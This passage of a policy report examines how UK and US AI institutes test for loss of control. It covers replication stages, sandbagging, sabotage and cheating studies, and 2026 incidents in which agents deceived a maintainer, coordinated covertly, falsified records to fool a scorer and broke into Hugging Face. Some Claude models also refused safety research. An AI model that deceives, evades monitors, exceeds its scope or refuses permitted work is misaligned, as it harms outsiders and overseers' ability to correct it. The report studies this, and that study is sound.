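The parent ministry explains some of this. Most of these institutes belong to, or depend on, ministries that promote science and industry. These ministries want companies to trust AI and sell it abroad, so they have good reason to test for leaks, bias and unreliable answers. The Korean plan to make domestic test results count in other countries is as much a trade policy as a safety policy. But the British institute also began under a technology department and named loss of control from the start, while France's institute reports to a security body and doesn't name it. The choices of individual ministers and advisers probably mattered at least as much.

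An institute's size affects what it can test more than what it says it covers. Any institute can mention loss of control on its website, but Kim points out that testing agents takes long tasks, repeated runs and a lot of computing power. An institute with 30 people has to choose what to test. It makes sense for the South Korean institute to test Korean-language safeguards, because the UK institute is unlikely to do it for them. But a finding that a model can copy itself is about as useful in Seoul as in London, so a small institute can reasonably leave that test to a larger one.

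This division of labour works only if the larger institutes have access to new models and share their findings. In 2026 the American centre stopped publishing its evaluations and the British institute temporarily lost access to new American models, so an institute that relied on their tests would at times have gone without them.

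## Whether loss of control can be tested now: what the institutes' evaluations found

The British institute tests for loss of control by measuring the abilities that a model would need to escape its overseers. Since June 2025 the US centre's mission has been to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Neither institute can test the final outcome, because a laboratory that produced a real loss of control would have no way to end the experiment. The disagreement is over whether a government can learn enough from scores on the separate abilities to justify the testers' time. Nearly all the published government results on the subject are British, so the answer depends largely on how good the British tests are.

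### Replication, one stage at a time

In line with its research agenda, the institute breaks each ability that could help a model escape into smaller skills and builds tests for them. It runs the tests on each new generation of models, so that rising scores can serve as a warning before any model has the full ability.

RepliBench, which the institute published in spring 2025, applies this method to replication in 20 evaluations. The institute, which abbreviates its name to AISI, gave the longer trend that December in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public summary of two years of tests on more than 30 leading systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the summary as a way to cut through hype and misinformation. The replication tasks in it cover four stages:

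1. Obtain a model's weights.
2. Obtain computing power, for instance by passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying capacity from a cloud provider.
3. Get a copy running on the new computers.
4. Keep the copy running and keep access to it.

In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time on the same 11. AISI normally gives each model ten attempts at a task and averages the results. It doesn't name the models because it wanted to show a trend rather than rank companies, and it withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Both decisions are reasonable, but they make the scores harder for outsiders to check.

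A model can have a high average score across the stages and still be very unlikely to complete all of them. Suppose a model succeeded 80% of the time at each of the first three stages and 5% of the time at the last. Its average would be 61%, but its chance of completing all four would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 2.6%. The actual results showed a similar pattern. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install a copy and keep it running. Multiplying the scores doesn't give a forecast either, because a real system could try again after a failure but would also have to go unnoticed the whole time.

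AISI concluded in December 2025 that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, and it had no evidence that any model had tried to do so spontaneously. The conclusion and the scores are now about a year old, and AISI did not announce a newer replication score or a second edition of the report in any post it listed up to 26 October 2026.

The institute's hacking tests do not measure replication, but they suggest how fast such results can go out of date. Within months, models went from completing parts of a simulated attack to completing whole ones. For the 2025 report, the institute placed models in a simulated computer network where a full attack had nine steps. The models increasingly managed the easiest of the first three steps but seldom the other two. By spring 2026, two models had each completed one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. The Decoder's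 *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos then completed all of them.

### Task length and deliberate underperformance

An agent that had to find money, rent a server and move a copy of itself there would need to work for a long time without help. The length of tasks that models can finish alone is therefore relevant to loss of control, although most of those tasks are harmless. AISI measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert.

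| What AISI measured | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 11 replication evaluations | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer) |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-year) |
| Length of hacking task that models can complete unaided half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-year) |

AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, a limit of one hour would rise to nearly three hours in a year. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would raise a one-hour limit to almost six hours in a year. According to The Decoder, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was the start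 of a new trend or a single jump.

Even these figures may be too low. Testers normally limit an agent's computing power, and AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit changes how difficult a task the agent can solve.

A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. AISI's research agenda had made sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, a priority, and the Trends Report summarises its findings up to late 2025. Some models can underperform when told to, subtly enough that automated checks miss it. To see whether models also do this unprompted, AISI automatically searched more than 2,700 records of its own past tests. It found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, but a few models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied on what the models had written, so it could have missed a model that underperformed without mentioning it.

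### What models do unprompted

In April 2026 the institute published two rounds of tests on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. AI companies already use their models for such research, and a model that quietly spoiled the work could make its successors less safe. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports the first round, which tested four models as assistants inside a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the Claude models often refused to help with safety research.

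The second round used 297 scenarios and four newer Anthropic models, two of them not yet released. In some scenarios, the model was doing research that threatened its own continued operation. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* again reports no unprompted sabotage, and the refusals had almost disappeared in the two newest models.

In a harder version of the test, the institute gave each model the record of a task in which sabotage had already begun, and checked whether the model exposed the sabotage or continued it. Claude Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. When the record contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its outward account differed from its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with between 5% and 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know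 why the models differed. The set-up is artificial, but in a company that uses several models, one may well take over another's unfinished work.

The absence of unprompted sabotage is good news, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the institute had run each of the 297 scenarios once, and the scenarios were independent, finding no sabotage would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1%. At that rate, a company whose agents carried out 10,000 similar tasks a week would have about 100 cases of sabotage a week.

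Cheating was far more common. In July 2026 the institute examined hacking exercises in which models had to find a hidden code while staying within the task's scope and rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, without being prompted to. When the institute asked them afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. One model tried to get into the institute's own test systems after a set-up error had made its exercise impossible.

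These are the institute's clearest laboratory results on models crossing a limit without instruction. However, the models broke rules to finish the job the testers had given them, and AISI uses "cheating" without implying intent to deceive. A model that cheats to win an exercise may have quite a different fault from one that ruins its employer's research. Cheating did not become more or less frequent as models became more capable, and AISI suspects that the details of each model's training matter more.

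In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services it relies on.

### Why models misbehave

Measuring how often a model misbehaves doesn't show why it does. An assistant that deletes a message about its own replacement might want to survive or might have misread an ambiguous instruction. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tried to separate such explanations by changing one feature of a situation at a time. They built 11 simulated situations, most of them in workplaces, and ran 23 models through them 628,653 times. In one, an AI assistant decides which messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends switching the assistant off.

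The researchers varied 12 features. Six of them they called strategic, because these should matter to a system that pursues a goal of its own. They included a threat to replace the system, a conflict between its goal and its operators' goal, and human review of its actions. The other six should matter less to such a system, for instance the date of the scenario or an explicit instruction not to act in ways people would disapprove of. The team then fitted this formula to the results:

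P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

P is the probability that a model does something its operators have not authorized, b is the starting level for that model in that situation, and each c is the effect of one feature. The formula measures effects as changes in the odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, so they count as effects of about the same size.

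Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with its operators', multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5. That would raise the rate of misbehaviour from 2% to about 3%, or from 50% to 60%. In most models, strategic features accounted for 30% to 70% of the explained variation. Explicit instructions also had large effects. More capable models were not more strategic overall, though some evidence suggested that they reacted more strongly to conflicting goals.

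The institute's summary for general readers, AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, takes the results as support for the view that misbehaviour in earlier experiments was partly genuine misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues are more careful, and two of their findings justify the caution:

- Whether the misbehaviour would actually achieve anything made little difference to the models. A system in pursuit of a goal ought to care about that, although the researchers suspect that their scenarios conveyed the information too subtly.
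- The newest Claude models reacted most strongly to conflicting goals, but especially in one scenario. A user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the models often asked for clarification before they would send it. This counted as misbehaviour in the study, but many employers would call it prudent.

The study also can't show how common misbehaviour is. In the first versions of the scenarios the researchers typically saw none, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. They took care not to favour any one feature or model, which helps keep comparisons between them fair but doesn't make the overall rates representative.

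### The October 2026 review

Uuk and colleagues graded the published experiments instead of running new ones. They selected 19 studies and matched them to eight properties that writers on loss of control regard as important, such as deception and self-replication. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all. Three of the researchers independently scored each one on three questions, and the majority decided:

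- Does the experiment measure the property it is supposed to measure?
- Does it cover the whole of that property?
- Would the result hold in real use?

Each answer was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". If most answers were "proceed with caution", the property was "weakly plausible" when the experiment's results supported it and "weakly implausible" when they contradicted it. If most were "reasonable", the property was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". Only one assessment received a "highly" grade, and it rated models' knowledge of their own situation "highly implausible". The team then combined the judgements for each property.

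| Property | Assessments for | Assessments against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting and planning independently | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Pursuing a wrong goal learned in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting flaws in the reward used in training | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
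| Knowledge of its own situation | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of the event. Twenty of the 25 assessments support the property in question, and the grades are low mainly because the experiments were artificial. None scored "reasonable" on whether its result would hold in real use. Supporters of the American list of demonstrable risks can fairly point out that, by this standard, researchers have not yet firmly demonstrated any of the eight properties. But the review does not support the further claim that testing for them is a waste of time, since Uuk and colleagues want more and better tests.

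A defender of the British programme could accept much of this and still object that the review relies on older models. It covers studies collected up to August 2025, and the newest models in them date from the middle of that year. The review rated models' knowledge of their own situation "weakly implausible". Eight months after the cut-off, AISI found that all four models in its sabotage tests could, when asked, reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use. This ability is only one part of what the review means by knowledge of their own situation, but it is the part that matters most to a tester.

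The verdict on replication is open to a similar objection. RepliBench is the only study that counts against replication, because the models of early 2025 fell short of what it would require. But the Trends Report used the same benchmark as evidence that the ability was growing quickly. Both readings are correct, but a government that wants early warning needs to know how fast the scores are rising, which a verdict on models from a single period can't show.

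The rules for combining studies make this worse. A property can become "highly plausible" only if no study provides evidence against it. Taken literally, this rule means that RepliBench's result for 2025 models would keep replication out of that category even if a later model copied itself in a perfect experiment. Uuk and colleagues invite others to update their judgements, and a sensible update would exclude studies of obsolete models.

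Other choices in the review favoured the British side. The team prioritised influential studies, and striking results attract more attention than experiments in which nothing happened. The team acknowledges that this probably tilted the collection towards positive findings, so a complete search might have produced lower grades. It also looked mostly at models' abilities, because there was much less research on what they tend to do.

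### Difficulties on both sides

Test results are harder to trust when models recognise that they are being tested. A model might behave well because it knows it is being watched, which would make the sabotage results too reassuring, or it might treat a dramatic scenario as a story and play the villain, which would make other results too alarming. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute described a new tool that imitates the conditions of real use more closely. The April 2026 tests suggest that the tool did not solve the problem, although a model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily consider the possibility unprompted.

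The replication scores do not show what a model would do unasked, and a model that never misbehaves in the sabotage tests may still be highly capable of causing damage. The danger depends on the same model having both the ability and the tendency to cause harm in the same situation. None of the published British results measures the two together for replication.

Samples are smaller than they look. Järviniemi and colleagues had more than 600,000 runs but only 11 situations, several of them variations on the same story. More runs would make the estimates for those situations more precise but would not show what happens in others. In the review, half of the properties rest on two studies each and one on a single study. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs are putting pressure on evaluators and that some now get far less time with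 a model before its release, which leaves them less time to improve on these samples.

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, the opposite error from sandbagging. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand to rule out cheating, which slows the work further. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that leading models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

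### Results that would change minds

Anyone who wants a demonstration before funding tests should be persuaded by a contained experiment in which a model, without instruction, completed every stage of replication in a setting it didn't take for a test. A second team would have to repeat the result, and the researchers would need to show that the behaviour faded when they removed the model's reason for it, as Järviniemi and colleagues tried to do with milder misconduct. Repeated cases of unprompted sabotage under the same conditions would be nearly as persuasive and much safer to look for.

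The British case would weaken if models kept improving at everything else for several generations while their scores on the last two stages of replication did not improve. It would also weaken if models that did well on the separate tasks kept failing when testers combined the tasks. A continued absence of sabotage would be stronger evidence once models could no longer tell the tests from real work. The institute may already know how the newest models do on the last stages of replication, but its latest published scores are for models from 2025.

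## Whether loss of control has begun: the agent incidents of 2026

In October 2023, British officials called catastrophic loss of control hypothetical. In July 2026, AI agents in two tests, one run by OpenAI and the other by UK AISI, attacked people and companies unconnected to their tasks, although nobody had told them to. People regained control both times, and the argument since then has been about what the attacks mean.

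### The British institute's own incident

The British test was a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

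AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions against real people and organisations in ten runs. Two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found the messages and reused its accounts.

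The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on the morning of the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They found no resulting harm, but AISI admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being alert because there was no reliable technical barrier.

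AISI gave several reasons for the behaviour. The exercise was hard, and faulty instructions sometimes led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. These reasons don't fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended and still behaved this way.

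AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened control over internet access, introduced monitoring of tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published by AISI on 1 October, announced that AISI could resume most of its testing.

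### The inquiry into alignment

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why a model had attacked strangers, which the security changes did not explain. It replayed the incident with simulated replies so that nobody outside was at risk.

An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let Mythos 5 continue, and separately asked it about the same situation. With about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

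During the original incident, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. An honest mistake would partly excuse it, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that its arguments were often plainly invalid and that the invalid ones always favoured continuing. For example, the model often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, but they lacked the information about training that could confirm it.

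They also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
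| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column matters because a model that gives up when it can't open an email account may carry on once it can. GPT-5.5's zero is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which may be why they behaved better. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools' output was fabricated, so it may not have expected to hurt anyone.

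### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research produced it after six days at OpenAI.

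OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It had accidentally given some of them impossible exercises. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the exercises. They did not submit these answers because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so submitting the answers would have worked. The agents instead organised research into deceiving the scorer. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some agents agreed to run experiments that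 would probably ruin their own results but help the others.

This research led the agents to attack Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked. They broke into its servers on 11 July, and about 700 took part. In their written reasoning, they described the attack as unethical and outside their task, and gave the possible benefit to the group as their reason for joining. METR also examined about 1,300 records of agents' work and found that at least 96 contained falsified entries. These entries were small trials meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but human overseers also rely on such records.

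Many of the agents' runs ended at the same time on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, halted its cyber tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face a day later. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

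METR could investigate only what OpenAI agreed to. The two organisations settled on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigation did not cover the agents' earlier message boards, which they had used in training since May, or their later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

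### The two cases and the definition

The 2025 definition has two halves: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and there is no clear path to regaining it.

| Element | AISI's test | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Did agents act without human direction? | Yes | Yes |
| How long did the attack go unnoticed by the operator? | Up to three days | More than a week |
| Did agents work against oversight? | They deceived outsiders but did not attack AISI's systems | They used a forbidden channel and falsified some records |
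| Could the operator stop them? | Yes, within an hour of the alert | Yes, once it had noticed |
| Was there no clear path to regaining control? | No, there was one | No, there was one |

For a few days, both cases partly met the first half of the definition, because the operators had lost track of their agents but could still switch them off. Neither case met the second half, so neither was a loss of control. The same is true under the broader 2026 definition, though both cases are control incidents in the American sense.

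The cases still weaken the claim that the risk is only hypothetical. OpenAI's agents showed some of both the disposition and the capability to reduce human control when they got around their isolation and tampered with records, even if they did it to pass an exam. A system that people cannot stop remains hypothetical. OpenAI's agents would have qualified if, for instance, they had kept running on servers that nobody could find.

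### An alignment failure or a security failure

Many people in AI safety regard the incidents as early failures of alignment and expect worse ones as agents learn to hide their reasoning. One of the investigators at OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and adds that it may be the last. The British case best supports this view because the agent did not have to break out of anything. AISI had given it internet access, which it used to invent colleagues and bully a stranger.

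The rate of attempted attacks in the simulated exercises also rose worryingly between models, from 0% to 7% to 32% over three OpenAI models and from 8% to 60% between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. If practical barriers are holding some models back, more skilled models will overcome them. Motivated reasoning could also defeat the AI monitors that developers rely on. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's bad arguments made its actions look justified.

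Security practitioners mostly see the incidents as failures to take basic precautions. AISI turned off the filters, allowed internet access and did not watch the tests as they ran. OpenAI let agents it wanted to isolate share a software store not designed to keep users apart. On this view, it hardly matters why an agent misbehaves, because a sound test environment has to contain it anyway. AISI (2026) accepts that the environment has to do this. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents*, an essay on software testing, adds that many failures to respect a task's limits can be tested as ordinary system failures, but it excludes models that deliberately set out to defeat the tests.

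Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) offers some support for the security reading. The company searched about 481 million records, mostly with automated methods, and found four cases of its models breaking into outside systems. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had given it to them. Such incidents therefore seem to require unusual conditions, and a model misinformed about its situation is easier to excuse than Mythos 5 was in Britain.

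However, poor containment explains how an agent could reach its victims, but not why it tried to deceive them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both a failure of operational security and motivated reasoning combined with a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) uses the term "genie behavior", which fits agents that do what their users ask by means nobody wanted.

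The British incident is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because AISI sells no models, was embarrassed by the incident and lost two months of its most sensitive tests. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators had suspected a stunt to show off the developers' powerful tools.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the two camps. They agree that the incidents are primarily a security problem and that existing methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't think those methods will be enough for more capable agents, so they want investment in research on controlling agents, in turning existing research into usable tools, and in changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They expect an extra dollar to achieve more if spent on control than on alignment.

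They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather defend against specific dangers, the most urgent of which is now hacking. They find it encouraging that the behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to risks that arise before a model's release.

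Their preference for control is reasonable in the short term, because a good barrier works whatever the agent's motive. It is less safe in the long term, because many control methods depend on reading an agent's records and reasoning, and both incidents gave reasons to trust these less. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved and treats oversight as more important for that reason. If oversight is also getting harder, governments can't rely on control alone.

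### Evidence that would separate the readings

The most useful test would give agents clear limits and a solvable task in a well-contained environment, then count attempted attacks instead of successful ones. If attempts almost disappeared, poor instructions and broken exercises would explain most of the incidents. AISI's instruction not to attack cut the rate from 100% of samples to 12%, which suggests that clear limits help a great deal but are not enough. However, the researchers put the instruction in the agent's summary of its own work, and the result might differ if the operator gave the instruction in the usual way.

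The low scores of the newest Anthropic models would be evidence against a worsening alignment problem if they held up in settings the models did not think were tests. Records from ordinary use would help check this, because hacking exercises reward persistence and rule-breaking, which office work usually doesn't. Kapoor and Narayanan's position would be stronger if companies improved their controls and incidents became rarer while agents became more capable, and weaker if well-protected companies kept having incidents.

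It also matters whom an agent deceives. OpenAI's agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer. The alignment reading would be much harder to dispute if investigators found agents hiding their work from the people in charge when no score was at stake. To find out where such behaviour comes from, investigators would need access to the training data and the models themselves, but METR could not query the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

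### New duties for governments, and AISI's reply

METR counts 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had already acted against their users' intentions, broken out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It has asked companies to track such incidents systematically and to let outside researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The British or the American institute could do this work, but only with the companies' consent.

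In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Mehta (2026) argued that the Hugging Face attack exposed deep flaws in AI regulation and in the developers' security, and called on the American government to respond. Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. Liability would give companies a reason to pay for containment without officials having to specify the method, but it takes effect only after someone has been harmed. The American government chose voluntary guidance, the Key Practices.

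Britain's AISI is also not seeking to impose requirements. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. The institute plans to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, which moves its work to an earlier stage of development. A test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which an unreleased prototype carried out during an internal evaluation.

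AISI's advice on containment carries less authority because the institute failed to contain its own agents. It left Mythos 5 on the open internet without dedicated monitoring, even though studying such behaviour is part of its job. In its defence, AISI wrote that the agents' behaviour was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", and that a controlled evaluation was the place to find it before more capable models were widely used.

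The reply is partly fair. AISI detected the problem itself, published an account a week later and then investigated the model's conduct in a way few developers have matched. An institute that never saw dangerous behaviour would not be testing hard enough. But the evaluation was not well controlled, and the maintainer who received the malicious code had not agreed to take part. AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had been too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. It has since given METR the transcripts for an independent review.

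## Whether governments should pay for the remedy: the British Alignment Project

An evaluation can reveal that a model attacks strangers or hides its work, but preventing this takes further research. The US centre's mission is to measure risks and write guidelines. The British institute (AISI) also pays outside researchers to look for remedies. In March 2025 it warned that remedies were falling behind AI's capabilities, and on 30 July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

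### The fund and its backers

The fund began with just over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 new backers had raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic provides computing resources.

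| Backers | From July 2025 | From February 2026 | Stated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and research funders | AISI; Canadian institute; CIFAR; UK Research and Innovation; Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Australia's AI safety institute | AISI runs the fund and advises researchers; no separate sums |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services; Anthropic | OpenAI; Microsoft | Amazon: up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Anthropic: computing. OpenAI: £5.6 million. Microsoft: no separate sum |
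| Foundations and investors | Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy | No separate sums; private funders may also invest in start-ups |

The government's announcements don't give its own share, so the £27 million is not a measure of what British taxpayers spent.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Researchers could also get computing credits and regular advice from the institute's alignment team. A mathematician may need little more than a salary, but a researcher who trains models and compares the results needs far more computing power than most universities can offer.

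### Preventing the action or the attempt

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two questions. How can people prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if the systems attempt them? And how can people design systems that don't attempt such actions?

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its bank account. Research on the first question might produce a spending limit that the agent can't change, or another system that checks every payment. These should work even if the agent tries to steal. Research on the second question would look for a way to train the agent not to try.

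The institute already expected barriers to become unreliable as systems grew more capable. Training may fail without anyone noticing, because an agent that behaves well might only be waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. Kapoor and Narayanan expect an extra dollar to achieve more if spent on control than on alignment, so they would presumably favour research on barriers. The fund accepts projects on both.

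### From a safety argument to a problem somebody can solve

In May 2025 the institute's alignment team believed that no known technical safeguard would be reliable for systems beyond AGI. In a post about its research agenda, UK AISI described a way of finding out exactly what is missing. It uses the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers write such arguments for nuclear plants, but nobody can yet write a complete one for a highly capable AI system. The team therefore works with incomplete sketches:

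1. It chooses a promising approach to alignment.
2. It writes down the claims that would all have to be true for the approach to make a system safe.
3. It identifies the claims that nobody can yet support.
4. It turns each gap into a self-contained problem for an existing field, and looks for experts there who don't yet work on alignment.

The team began with honesty, because many of the ways in which a misaligned system could do great harm involve deceiving people. People could also ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous. The approach it chose was debate, Irving's proposal from before he joined the institute, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who wins. The sketch has four main claims:

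| Claim | What could go wrong | Field that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the systems to debate well | A system avoids trying certain behaviour in training, so training can't reward or correct it | Learning theory |
| The debate rewards correct answers | A liar wins with an argument that nobody can refute, or judges make predictable mistakes | Complexity theory; cognitive science |
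| The systems behave the same way in real use | Unfamiliar situations make them dishonest again | Machine learning |
| Correct answers most of the time are enough | A system chooses when to be wrong | Learning theory |

A reader who didn't expect debate to succeed replied that many of these problems would be worth solving anyway, and the team agreed this was important. A method that produced only problems about debate would be a much riskier use of public money.

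### A lie that nobody can refute

Debate is supposed to let people supervise work that they can't check in full. Suppose an AI system claims that a bridge design is safe and supports this with a calculation of 1,000 steps, too many for the engineer to check. A second system looks for a mistake and points to step 612. The engineer checks only that step, and if it is wrong, the first system loses. Systems trained this way should learn to be honest, because an opponent can win by exposing a lie.

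An experiment with people exposed a weakness in debate. When Irving worked at OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes, who ran debates about physics problems in front of judges who didn't know the answers. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that she changed the rules to defeat several dishonest tricks but got stuck on one, in which the liar presented a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater could only object that something must be wrong somewhere, and the liar would answer that an opponent who knew of a flaw ought to be able to point to it.

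Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. They are a natural subject for complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A liar can produce one with a manageable amount of work, but the work of refuting it can grow exponentially. If each extra part doubled that work, 30 extra parts would multiply it by about a billion.

Somebody who has never worked on AI can tackle the problem in this form. The task is to find rules for a debate in which an honest player doesn't need vastly more effort than a liar. In the team's own candidate, prover-estimator debate, one system breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. This is meant to let the second system express doubt without locating the flaw.

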